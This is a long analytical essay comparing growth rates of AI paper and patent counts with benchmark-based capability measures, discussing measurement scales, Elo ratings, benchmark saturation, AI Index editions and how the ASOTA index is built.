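A rough test using arXiv data favours the view that papers count effort. If computing power doubled every two years from 1994 to 2019, it grew about 5,800-fold. With 175 times as many researchers, each had about 33 times as much computing power. Since 33^0.2 is about 2, papers per researcher should have doubled unless productivity fell. But preprints grew slightly less than the inflow of new authors did. New authors are an imperfect measure of all active researchers, however, and the two comparisons start from slightly different dates.

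Price also proposed a way for the literature to grow by itself. In the 1965 paper, the average paper receives one citation a year and a new paper cites about 12 others, so existing papers give rise to about 8% more each year. This is closer to arithmetic than to a causal explanation. Every citation one paper receives is a reference in another, so the same two averages would imply 8% growth even if funding alone decided how many papers people wrote.

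### How much of AI's growth is the growth of science

If all of science is publishing more, part of the growth in AI papers has nothing to do with AI. Bornmann and colleagues found that the scientific literature has grown by 4.10% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling every 17.3 years. Growth has been faster since 1952, at 5.08% a year, doubling every 14.0 years. In the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, the post-war rate was 5.51%, doubling every 12.9 years.

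These rates come from cumulative totals, which should make little difference over so long a period. Subtracting the continuous growth rate of all science from that of AI removes the baseline. Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI papers double every ten years, which is a continuous rate of 0.069 a year. The rate for all science since 1952 is 0.050. The difference is 0.020 after rounding, so AI's share of the scientific literature would take about 35 years to double. Its share of the literature in the physical and technical sciences would take 44 years.

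On these figures, the general growth of science accounts for about 70% of the long-run growth rate of AI papers, and a shift towards AI accounts for the remaining 30%. The ten-year doubling time is therefore a poor measure of progress in AI specifically, since most of that growth would have occurred even if AI had stayed a constant fraction of science.

Recent growth, by contrast, mostly reflects a real shift of researchers and papers towards computing. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (Küll, 2022) reports that yearly computer science submissions to arXiv rose from under 10,000 in 2011 to 60,000 in 2021. Their share of all arXiv submissions rose from 10% to over a third, doubling about every six years. But a field can attract many more people without improving any faster.

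Publication counts can also miss effort. The literature grew more slowly between 1881 and 1952, at 3.78% a year, and publication declined during the world wars. Bornmann and colleagues point out that research continued in wartime, possibly with more vigour, but governments kept much of it secret. They also warn that researchers can split one piece of work into several papers, and that more publications need not mean a similar increase in usable knowledge.

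### Testing patents against measured performance

Testing the effort view directly requires technologies for which researchers have measured performance and patents separately. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several co-authors ran such tests on "technological domains", each a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. Examples are batteries, wind turbines, magnetic resonance imaging and integrated circuits.

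Magee, Basnet, Funk and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, collected performance data and patent output for 28 domains. If performance grows exponentially at a continuous rate k, and patent output grows exponentially at a rate w, then performance is a power of patent output:

performance = constant × patents^(k/w)

For example, if k is 0.20 and w is 0.05, the exponent is 4, and each doubling of patent output goes with a sixteenfold improvement in performance. The two rates can therefore differ greatly even when a smooth curve relates the two series.

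In all 28 domains, an exponential trend over time fitted performance well, with an R-squared above 0.7. In nine of them, however, the power-law fit between patents and performance had an R-squared below 0.5. Two rising series can fit each other well even if they are unrelated, so these poor fits are more informative than the good ones. In those nine domains, performance kept improving exponentially while patenting followed a different path.

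Other features of patents tracked progress better. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared the patents of 28 domains with measured rates of improvement. Domains improved faster if their patents were cited more often by later patents, were more recent, or built on newer knowledge. The average number of citations a patent received within three years of publication, which combines importance and immediacy, had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation between domains.

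This measure depends partly on effort. A patent in a field where many people are filing has more chances to be cited in its first three years, so a surge in patents could raise the measure even if the technology weren't improving any faster.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) extended the work to 30 domains in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*. Their best predictor of a domain's improvement rate was the centrality of its patents in the citation network. A patent's centrality is roughly the number of citation paths from earlier to later patents that pass through it. A domain with many central patents probably draws on, and contributes to, a wide range of other technologies.

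*Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) then used centrality to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 domains covering 97% of US patents. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal, to 228.8% for managing networks of client-server applications. The number of patents in a domain had little relation to its estimated rate.

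Most of the fastest domains were software, which suggests that AI would also be near the top. But the method is best supported where performance data exist, which is mainly in hardware. The highest software estimates are extrapolations, so they don't measure how quickly AI improves.

### What counts are still good for

Document counts have some advantages over performance measures. Literature databases cover centuries of publications, while few AI benchmarks stay useful for even ten years. Analysts can also apply one counting rule to every country and field, which lets them compare Chinese output with American, or AI with chemistry. A record benchmark score belongs to one system and doesn't show how much research went into it. Papers and patents are therefore better evidence of where people and money are going.

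Benchmark indices also reflect effort to some extent. A popular topic counts for more in the ASOTA Index partly because many people work on it, and critics object to paper counts for the same reason.

Counts do sometimes move with performance. In Douglas and Verstyuk's data, AI patents have done so since 2012, and in many of the domains that Magee and colleagues studied, patents and performance rose together closely enough to fit a power law. Where such a relationship is stable, an analyst could work out the exponent from years in which both are known, then use patents to estimate performance.

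The nine poor fits rule out a general law that patents and performance must rise together, but the two may still do so in some cases. An exponent estimated from one period can fail in the next if companies hire more researchers, funding jumps, or employers change what they reward. A surge in AI papers or patents is therefore weak evidence of faster technical progress until someone checks how much of it comes from more authors and larger budgets.

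## The case that a growth rate depends on the chosen scale

Papers and patents are countable units, so anyone who counts them by the same rule gets the same growth rate. AI capability has no such unit. A benchmark can show that one system does better than another, but how much better depends on how researchers express the score. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that slopes, speed-ups and extrapolations of benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units, and that most do not. If so, part of the gap between ten years for papers and about three for benchmarks comes from the choice of scale.

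### One benchmark, several growth rates

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 80% at the start, 90% a year later and 95% after two years. The table expresses these results in five ways. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure. The inverse of the error rate is the average number of tasks attempted per failure.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Doubling time, first year | Doubling time, second year |
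|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 5.9 years | 12.8 years |
| Points above guessing, if each question has two options | 30 | 40 | 45 | 2.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Odds of success | 4 | 9 | 19 | 0.85 years | 0.93 years |
| Inverse of the error rate | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Tenth root of the inverse error rate | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 10 years | 10 years |

Progress slows sharply when measured by accuracy. The odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 2.25 and then 2.11, so their growth slows only slightly, and the inverse error rate doubles every year. The tenth root of the inverse error rate doubles every ten years, as the number of AI papers does. Progress speeds up if it is measured by 2 raised to the power of the inverse error rate, which gives 32, then 1,024, then 1,048,576. Nobody would choose that last scale, but it puts the three results in the same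 order as the others do, so the ranking alone can't rule out any scale.

Several of these rates correctly describe a particular quantity. In the first year, the number of correct answers rose by 12.5% and the number of errors halved. The dispute begins when someone treats one of these figures as the growth rate of capability.

The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) corrects an earlier claim that image recognition was "slowing down", which relied on shrinking gains in accuracy. The post now prefers the negative logarithm of the error rate, because accuracy must flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the errors disappear. The invented benchmark improves in a straight line on that scale. The ASOTA Index of Douglas and Verstyuk also depends on the chosen scale. Its formula treats the invented benchmark's first-year improvement as 12.5% if the benchmark reports accuracy,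 but as 50% if it reports the error rate.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how one can change their numbers without losing information.

An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only an order, so any rescaling that preserves the order is allowed. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a 100% increase, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68 degrees, or 36%. It is still as large as a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the unit can change, and a length that doubles in inches also doubles in centimetres.

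Percentage growth and doubling times make sense only on a ratio scale. Stevens also held that only ratio scales properly permit logarithms, which every log-linear fit requires. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes the principle that analysts should use only statistics that stay the same when they replace one legitimate scale with another. If a benchmark only ranks systems by ability, a growth rate in ability fails this test.

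Counts of papers and patents are ratio scales, and so is accuracy as a count of correct answers. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the problem lies in inferring ability from the score. Someone who answers six questions out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who answers four. Document counts have a similar weakness if, as Price thought, the number of important results grows more slowly than the number of papers.

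Growth rates still depend on the chosen scale when statistical models estimate ability from many tests. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies these ability estimates as an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, which rules out percentage growth. The essay adds that even the scale's equal steps depend on the curve the analyst assumes between ability and test scores. Other curves can fit the same test scores about as well and give different steps.

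Statisticians have long disputed how strictly to apply these categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that Stevens' terms ignore decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens thought that, strictly, psychologists shouldn't average ordinal data, but he conceded that they often got fruitful results by doing so. A trend on a doubtful scale may therefore still predict future scores on that scale, but its doubling time cannot be validly compared with that of paper counts.

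### Chess ratings and winning odds

Chess shows how a change of scale can turn a straight line into exponential growth. Elo ratings are an interval scale, because predictions depend only on the difference between two players:

odds = 10^(difference / 400)

Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would not change any prediction, so a program rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500. Odds do form a ratio scale, on which zero strength means always losing and doubling a player's strength doubles the player's odds against every opponent. A program that gains 40 Elo points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 26% a year and double every three years.

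Douglas and Verstyuk divide Elo ratings by 400, which by the formula above gives a base-10 logarithm, but they take natural logarithms of papers, patents and the language and image scores. To make the chess figures comparable, they would have to multiply them by ln 10, or about 2.3. They don't describe this conversion, and without it the growth rate for chess would be too low by a factor of about 2.3.

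Their doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years for chess nevertheless seems right for the odds of winning, where it corresponds to a gain of 40 to 48 Elo points a year. If it came from the unconverted series, the gain would be 92 to 111 points a year. Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, gives the Swedish association's top program a rating of 3,586. Counting back at 92 points a year puts the best program of 1990 below 550, a beginner's level. Counting back at 48 points a year gives about 2,000, the level of a strong club player, which is far more plausible for 1990.

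If they fitted the unconverted chess series, chess performance would seem to double every 5.8 to 6.9 years, much closer to the doubling time for papers than it really is, and the R-squared of 0.79 would overstate how well their model fits.

Odds are a suitable measure of chess skill because being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning, which isn't true of most other skills. A model that outscores another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but this does not make it a thousand times better at programming.

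Even in chess, the odds scale stops separating programs once they are strong enough. The best programs rarely make a losing mistake, so games between them from the normal starting position mostly end in draws. Tournament organizers now start games from unbalanced positions to tell the programs apart. The top four programs on Sandin's list are within 17 points of one another, with margins of error of about 30 to 50 points, so the list does not show which is best.

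### Why progress on a test seems to stop

On a test with a maximum score, steady progress can look like a slowdown. Suppose a model scores 80% on a hypothetical benchmark and its errors halve every year. Its score rises to 90%, 95%, 97.5%, 98.8% and 99.4%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 10 percentage points in the first year to 0.6 in the fifth.

Smaller gains are also harder to distinguish from chance. If the test has 500 questions, the first year's gain is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so it is almost certainly real. The fifth year's gain is about equal to the standard error, so chance could easily explain it, even though errors halved in both years.

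Switching to the inverse error rate helps only if the answer key is right. If 2% of the listed answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly still has a measured error rate of 2%, so its inverse error rate can't rise above 50.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) was the first large survey of such plateaus and covered the period before chatbots became widespread. It included 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. Among the benchmarks with enough results, Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 record curves by shape: 460 resembled continuous growth, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden jump.

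A benchmark's curve can flatten because scores have reached their ceiling, but Ott and colleagues point out that the technology may instead have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in the test. The curve's shape also depends on the scale. The invented benchmark's curve levels off when results are measured by accuracy but keeps growing when they are measured by inverse error rate.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its estimated standard error, then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1. For 29 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks were private.

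The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, on a 500-question test where the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%, their method counts about 22 questions and gives an index of 0.67, just short of high saturation. With all 500 questions, the index is 0.0001, because a five-point gap is then very unlikely to be due to chance. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

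### Anchoring a scale outside the test

The main reply to the rescaling argument is that analysts can avoid an arbitrary scale by tying it to something outside the test that has a true zero and a natural unit, such as human working time, money or computing power. This rules out the tenth root and most other rescalings, because the outside quantity fixes the value of each score.

Anchoring a capability scale to human working time can turn linear growth into exponential growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that the best systems' scores on their capability scale rise roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year. But METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, grows exponentially with a system's score on that scale. The same progress therefore amounts to about 7.6-fold growth a year in hours.

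Hours are a ratio scale, but it is unclear whether twice the hours means twice the capability. The essay on the missing y-axis considers METR's estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, tasks of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a larger advance than everything in AI before it. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so exponential growth in hours might reflect only steady growth in ability. This is plausible, but no easier to prove than the claim that capability is proportional to time.

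Cost is closer to what users care about, but it gives a different growth rate for each use. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 tasks to the systems in the invented example and pays $50 to correct each error. Its bill falls from $10,000 to $5,000 and then $2,500, halving every year like the error rate. If the firm must also pay $20 to check each answer, the bill falls from $30,000 to $25,000 and then $22,500, a drop of 17% followed by 10%. An autopilot may be useless until failures are extremely rare, while a system that makes scientific discoveries could be valuable even if it usually fails.

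Analysts can also use computing power as an anchor by measuring how much of it developers need to reach a fixed result. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Calculating this figure requires a way to judge when two systems are equally capable, but not a unit of capability. However, the figure measures efficiency, and building an equally capable system with less computation is different from building a more capable one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent economic models of AI improving itself use this approach to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, and so describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

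Progress can also be measured in time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses an Anthropic safety threshold that depends on whether AI progress has reached double its expected rate, which Anthropic interprets as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined normally increase ninefold in a year, double the rate means an 81-fold increase, because the two ninefold increases multiply.

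This definition gives the same growth rate under any rescaling that preserves order. If systems normally take two years to go from 80% to 95%, a developer that does it in one has doubled the rate, whether progress is measured by accuracy, odds or inverse error rate. It is hard to know, however, what normal progress would have been beyond the best existing system. In the third year of the invented example, accuracy would reach 100% if the last gain were repeated, but 97.5% if errors halved again. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates normal progress by fitting trend lines to capability scores, so the result again depends on the scale.

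## How far the count depends on what is called AI

Any comparison of AI papers and patents with benchmark scores needs a definite growth rate for the papers and patents. Published counts give very different rates, depending on which documents the analyst treats as AI.

The best-known counts appear in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 computer-science papers on AI in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of 8.8% a year, or a doubling time of 8.2 years. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, which is growth of 28.6% a year, or a doubling time of 2.75 years.

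In 2024, however, papers grew by 6.3% and patents by 8.2%. At those rates, papers would double in about 11 years and patents in about 9. Patents grew three times as fast as papers over the whole period, but only slightly faster in its last year.

### Three editions of one index

Two earlier editions, Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024) and *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), allow the same calculation with older data.

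| Edition | Doubling time of papers, whole period | Doubling time of patents, whole period | Growth of patents, last year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.3 years (2010–22) | 2.4 years (2010–22) | 62.7% | 1.4 years |
| 2025 | 8.0 years (2013–23) | 2.6 years (2010–23) | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| 2026 | 8.2 years (2013–24) | 2.75 years (2010–24) | 8.2% | 8.8 years |

The long-run growth rate for papers hardly changed when Stanford HAI switched to a different database, OpenAlex, in 2025. Growth figures for a single year are far less reliable. In the 2024 edition, the number of papers rose by only 1.1% in 2022, and at that rate it would take 63 years to double. Joining the old series to the new one would give 240,000 papers in 2022 and 242,000 in 2023, but this 0.8% rise mixes real growth with the change of database.

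Stanford HAI also revises old figures. AI patents grew more than 31-fold between 2010 and 2022 according to the 2024 edition, but about 25-fold when calculated from the 2025 edition's figures. This changes the doubling time only from 2.4 to 2.6 years, because a revision matters less when the count has grown so much. Revisions also have little effect on the doubling time for AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The 2011 count was 845 in the 2024 edition and 1,549 in the 2026 edition. With 5.6 million projects in 2025, the doubling time is 1.1 years from the lower starting figure and 1.2 years from the higher one.

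### What makes a paper an AI paper

Stanford HAI finds AI papers in OpenAlex with the CSO Classifier, a program that sorts computer-science papers into about 15,000 topics. It looks for topic names in the title and abstract, adds topics whose names have a similar meaning, removes outliers, and then adds the broader areas that the remaining topics belong to. A paper can therefore enter the count because of how its authors describe it.

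Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index shows AI's share of computer-science papers nearly doubling, from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023. Dividing the number of AI papers by these shares gives about 472,000 computer-science papers in 2013 and 579,000 in 2023. The number not classified as AI therefore fell from about 370,000 to 337,000.

Computer science as a whole thus grew by 2% a year, and about three quarters of the growth rate of AI papers came from AI's rising share. Many researchers moved into AI, but others may have continued similar work in statistics, image processing or search and started calling it machine learning. A classifier based on titles and abstracts can't distinguish the two groups, so an unknown amount of the growth behind the 8.2-year doubling time is relabelling.

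The AI Index at least leaves out most papers that use AI in other sciences. A biologist who runs a standard image classifier on microscope pictures uses AI research but may add nothing to it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) tracks the share of papers using AI in each discipline and fits a separate exponential curve to each of three eras: machine learning, deep learning and generative AI. In every discipline, this share grew faster in each era than in the one before.

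Counting papers that apply AI methods in other sciences as AI research can change the growth rate a great deal. Suppose there are 100,000 papers on AI methods, a number growing by 5% a year, and 50,000 papers that apply the methods in other sciences, a number growing by 30%. The number of methods papers alone would double in about 14 years. The combined count would grow by 13% in the first year, a rate that would double it in under six years. Its growth would then speed up as applied papers made up more of the total.

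Some definitions include many such papers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the world's scientific literature into clusters of related papers and counts a cluster as AI if more than 10% of its papers are about AI. It found 4,124 AI clusters with "extreme growth", meaning at least 8% a year, when it used the average of the past three years, but only 597 when it used a forecast for the next three.

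A stricter count can fall even when a broader one rises. The 2026 AI Index also reports Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable AI models, which has 95 entries for 2025, fewer than for 2024. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the 2025 count is probably incomplete.

### Why preprints grow so much faster

Counts from arXiv give much shorter doubling times. According to Tang and colleagues, the yearly number of AI preprints rose roughly tenfold every six years up to 2019, doubling every 1.8 years. But the 148-fold rise they found from 1994 to 2019 corresponds to a doubling time of 3.5 years. Tenfold growth every six years would have produced a nearly 15,000-fold rise over the same period. The 1.8-year figure can therefore describe only part of the period, most likely the later years.

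Preprint growth also depends on what is counted as AI. Preprints on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rose 1,064-fold over the same 25 years, doubling every 2.5 years. A narrow topic that starts tiny nearly always grows faster than the field around it.

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of AI preprints doubled about every 23 months, or 1.9 years. They used four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and the machine-learning section of statistics. Tang and colleagues included computer vision, language and robotics but not the statistics section. Both teams relied on categories that authors choose when they submit, whereas Stanford HAI uses a program to classify papers by their text.

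For later years, the archive's official totals cover computer science as a whole. They rose from 70,084 articles in *Article statistics for 2022* to 136,823 in *Article statistics for 2025*, which is growth of 25% a year, or a doubling time of 3.1 years. The doubling time is 3.4 years if articles cross-listed in computer science from other fields are included.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, extended the official series to October 2026 while building a tool that recommends new papers. Submissions were 36.5% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. They also fitted log-linear trends, using January 2023 as a boundary they had chosen in advance.

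| Computer-science preprints on arXiv | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–22 | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| 2020–22 | 9.5% | 7.6 years |
| 2023–25 | 25.2% | 3.1 years |
| January 2023 to October 2026 | 29.5% | 2.7 years |
| January–October 2026 against the same months of 2025 | 36.5% | 2.2 years |

The doubling time ranges from 2.2 to 7.6 years even with one archive and one counting rule. The later growth also looks more like a break with the past when compared with the slow years from 2020 to 2022 than when compared with the full record since 2010.

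Computer science is a broad stand-in for AI, but less broad than it used to be. Chen and colleagues collected 148,150 papers first posted between October 2025 and October 2026 in five categories: AI, machine learning, language, vision and information retrieval. That equals 77% of all computer-science submissions in those months, although some of the papers may be listed mainly under another field.

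Preprint counts can also rise because more authors post to arXiv. Suppose AI papers double every 8.2 years, and the share posted there rises from 5% to 50% in a decade. The number of preprints would then double every 2.2 years. Growing use of arXiv could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the AI Index and the early preprint counts.

Tang and colleagues chose preprints because journals and conferences publish papers long after submission. Preprints are therefore better for current data, but a constant delay shifts the curve to the right without changing the growth rate. A change in the delay would distort the rate, as an incomplete final year does.

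### Four ways to find an AI patent

Patent applicants don't choose an AI category the way researchers do on arXiv, so analysts must decide afterwards which patents concern AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applies four methods of doing this to the same US patents, granted between 1990 and 2019. One method comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and another from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

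| Method | What makes a patent an AI patent | Patents found | Average yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains a term from a list, such as "machine learning" | 67,187 | 16% | 4.7 years |
| Science citations | The patent cites at least one paper in Web of Science's AI category | 178,004 | 15% | 5.0 years |
| WIPO | The patent has certain classification codes, keywords or combinations of them | 158,652 | 14% | 5.3 years |
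| USPTO | A machine-learning model, trained on examples, finds at least one of eight AI components | 595,047 | 13% | 5.7 years |

Fewer than 11,000 patents counted as AI under all four methods, less than 1.5% of those that counted under at least one. By 2019, AI accounted for about 3% of new US patents under the narrowest definition and 17% under the broadest.

The growth rates are much closer together than the totals. The USPTO method finds almost nine times as many patents as the keyword search, yet its average growth rate is only three percentage points lower. Hötte and colleagues found that the differences among the other three methods could easily be due to chance. All four doubling times are probably somewhat too short, because they are calculated from plain averages of yearly rates.

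The methods disagree more about the most recent years. In the same patent records, AI patenting was speeding up according to the keyword and WIPO methods but slowing down according to the science-citation and USPTO methods. The keyword method shows the strongest recent growth, possibly because many of its terms relate to deep learning.

The science-citation method also complicates comparisons of papers with patents, because it relies on the same Web of Science AI category that Douglas and Verstyuk use to count papers. As that literature grows, a patent has more AI papers to cite and a better chance of being counted as an AI patent, so the two series are not independent.

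Growth rates also differ between branches of AI. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) sorts patent families from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI built in. Patents for traditional robots grew gradually, while those for AI-enhanced robots took off in the early 2010s. The paper also cites figures from WIPO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) showing that patent applications for AI applied to robotics and control grew by about 55% a year from 2013 to 2016, doubling every 1.6 years.

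WIPO's *Technology Trends 2019* report found eight scientific papers on AI for every patented invention in 2010 and three in 2016. This drop implies that the continuous growth rate of inventions was about 16 percentage points higher than that of papers. The 2026 AI Index gives a difference of 17 points, although it uses other databases and a longer period. These two estimates of the difference are much closer to each other than the various estimates of how fast either papers or patents grew.

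The order is reversed for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and papers grew faster than patents. In a 2024 report, WIPO counted 733 patent families on generative AI in 2014 and more than 14,000 in 2023, which means they doubled every 2.1 years. Papers rose from 116 to more than 34,000 over the same period, doubling every 1.1 years. Whether papers or patents grow faster thus depends on which part of AI an analyst counts.

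### Grants, applications and China's share

Because the AI Index counts patents granted, the 8.2% growth it reports for 2024 reflects both earlier filings and how fast examiners work. If a patent office cut its average waiting time from three years to two in one year, it would decide about two years' worth of applications in that year. Grants would roughly double, even if inventors had filed no more applications.

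Published applications are more up to date than grants but include inventions that examiners later reject. Some datasets include both, such as the USPTO's AI patent dataset, which covers grants and applications published before a decision. *SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build monthly series, adding up each document's scores on the eight AI components so that no cut-off is needed for what counts as AI. But one invention can enter the total twice, first as an application and later as a grant. Rafe and colleagues state that their series measures documents rather than unique inventions, and that it uses the date of publication, not of invention.

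Which country issues the patents matters even more. China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, up from 69.7% in 2023, as reported in the 2025 edition of its index. Worldwide grants grew by 8.2%, but applying these shares to the two totals gives a rise of about 14% in China, from 85,400 to 97,300, and a fall of about 9% in the rest of the world, from 37,100 to 33,800. The fall outside China may be partly due to late records. The comparison also uses two editions of the index, but revisions between them changed the worldwide total for 2023 by only about 1%.

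Long-run growth is also much slower without China. If China's share in 2010 was between zero and 20%, AI patents in the rest of the world doubled every 4.1 to 4.5 years between 2010 and 2024, compared with every 2.75 years worldwide. Chinese AI patents must then have doubled at least once every two years.

Some of the Chinese growth reflects policy. Guidetti and colleagues describe a system in which the state steers companies towards AI, and universities and public bodies file a substantial share of the patents. Chinese local governments also paid applicants for patents for about two decades before the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase out the subsidies by 2025. Such payments encourage applicants to file patents they would otherwise consider not worth the cost, so ending them could slow growth in the count even if research does not slow.

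Citations suggest that the average Chinese AI patent has had less influence than the average American one. In the AI Index, American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, though the United States had only 12% of the grants in 2024. After ten years, about 19% of American AI patents remained uncited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. These figures suggest that a count weighted by citations would have grown more slowly, but they are an imperfect measure of quality because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and many Chinese patents are still new.

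Counts of AI papers by country are even less reliable. The share of AI papers for which OpenAlex lists no country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, probably because of a change in the records. A country's count can therefore fall even if its researchers publish just as many papers.

### Is the spread as large as the gap?

Douglas and Verstyuk found a doubling time of ten years for papers and patents, 3.3 to 4 times as long as the 2.5 to 3 years they found for benchmarks. Estimates for papers alone differ more: ten years is over five times the 1.8 years that Tang and colleagues give for preprints. Estimates for patents range from 2.75 to ten years, differing by about the same factor as Douglas and Verstyuk's two figures.

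Part of this spread comes from comparing different periods, as in Douglas and Verstyuk's own data. Among series that start in 2010 or later, patents double about as fast as benchmark scores, at least if Chinese patents are included, while the number of papers in OpenAlex takes about three times as long to double. Replacing those papers with computer-science preprints, which doubled every 3.4 years from 2010 to 2022, removes most of the remaining gap. Whether the indicators disagree can therefore depend on which series are compared.

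Document counts are still useful, because a count that keeps the same definition, countries and type of document for at least ten years has a fairly stable growth rate. The AI Index's long-run figure for papers stayed between 8.0 and 8.3 years through a change of database, and four very different definitions of an AI patent gave average growth rates within three percentage points of one another. But each rate describes a particular count, not AI research in general. The gap between ten years and three is therefore weak evidence against a shared growth rate, and a close match between one document count and one benchmark index would be equally weak evidence for it.

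## How benchmark results become one index

Just as anyone counting AI papers has to decide which papers are about AI, anyone building a benchmark index has to decide how to combine thousands of scores in different units into one number. The ASOTA Index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, METR's time horizon doubles within months, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in points, which have no doubling time. All three summarize how well AI systems perform, so much of an index's apparent growth rate may come from its builders' choices.

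### Chaining percentage gains

Douglas and Verstyuk calculate the ASOTA Index for every day. They start with how much each new record improves on the old one, using one formula for scores that should rise, such as accuracy, and another for scores that should fall, such as error rates:

- rising scores: improvement = new score / old record − 1
- falling scores: improvement = 1 − new score / old record

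For the invented benchmark whose record went from 80% to 90% correct, these formulas give 90/80 − 1 = 12.5% if it reports accuracy and 1 − 10/20 = 50% if it reports errors.

The formula for falling scores also rewards progress that comes in small steps. One paper that cuts the error rate from 20% to 5% contributes an improvement of 75%. If two papers get there by way of 10%, they contribute 50% each, or 100% in total, and a long series of tiny steps would contribute about 139%. A crowded field therefore raises the index more than a quiet one that makes the same progress. (As printed, the formula takes the highest earlier score as the old record even for errors, where lower is better. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

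The index includes scores on Atari video games, which can rise many times over, although Douglas and Verstyuk describe it as based on measures with a maximum. A game score that goes from 400 to 4,000 is an improvement of 900%. An accuracy score, which can't exceed 100%, could match that only if it started at 10% or lower. They mark ten jumps on their chart of the index and use Atari games as the examples for three of them.

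When several benchmarks have new records on the same day, the index uses their average improvement, weighted by the number of results each benchmark has received so far. For example, if a benchmark with 40 results improves by 2% and one with 10 results improves by 20%, the plain average is 11% but the weighted average is 5.6%. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 task-dataset pairs have at least ten results, so a small minority of popular benchmarks probably has much of the influence on the index.

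The average alone would overstate progress, because it leaves out all the benchmarks that did not improve that day. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore multiply it by the number of benchmarks that improved and divide by a total. In what they call the "expanding" version of the index, the total is every benchmark so far. In the "renewing" version, which they prefer, it is only the benchmarks added during the past year, so that obsolete tests do not hold the index down forever. They then chain the daily changes together:

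index today = index yesterday × (1 + average improvement × records today / benchmarks added in the past year)

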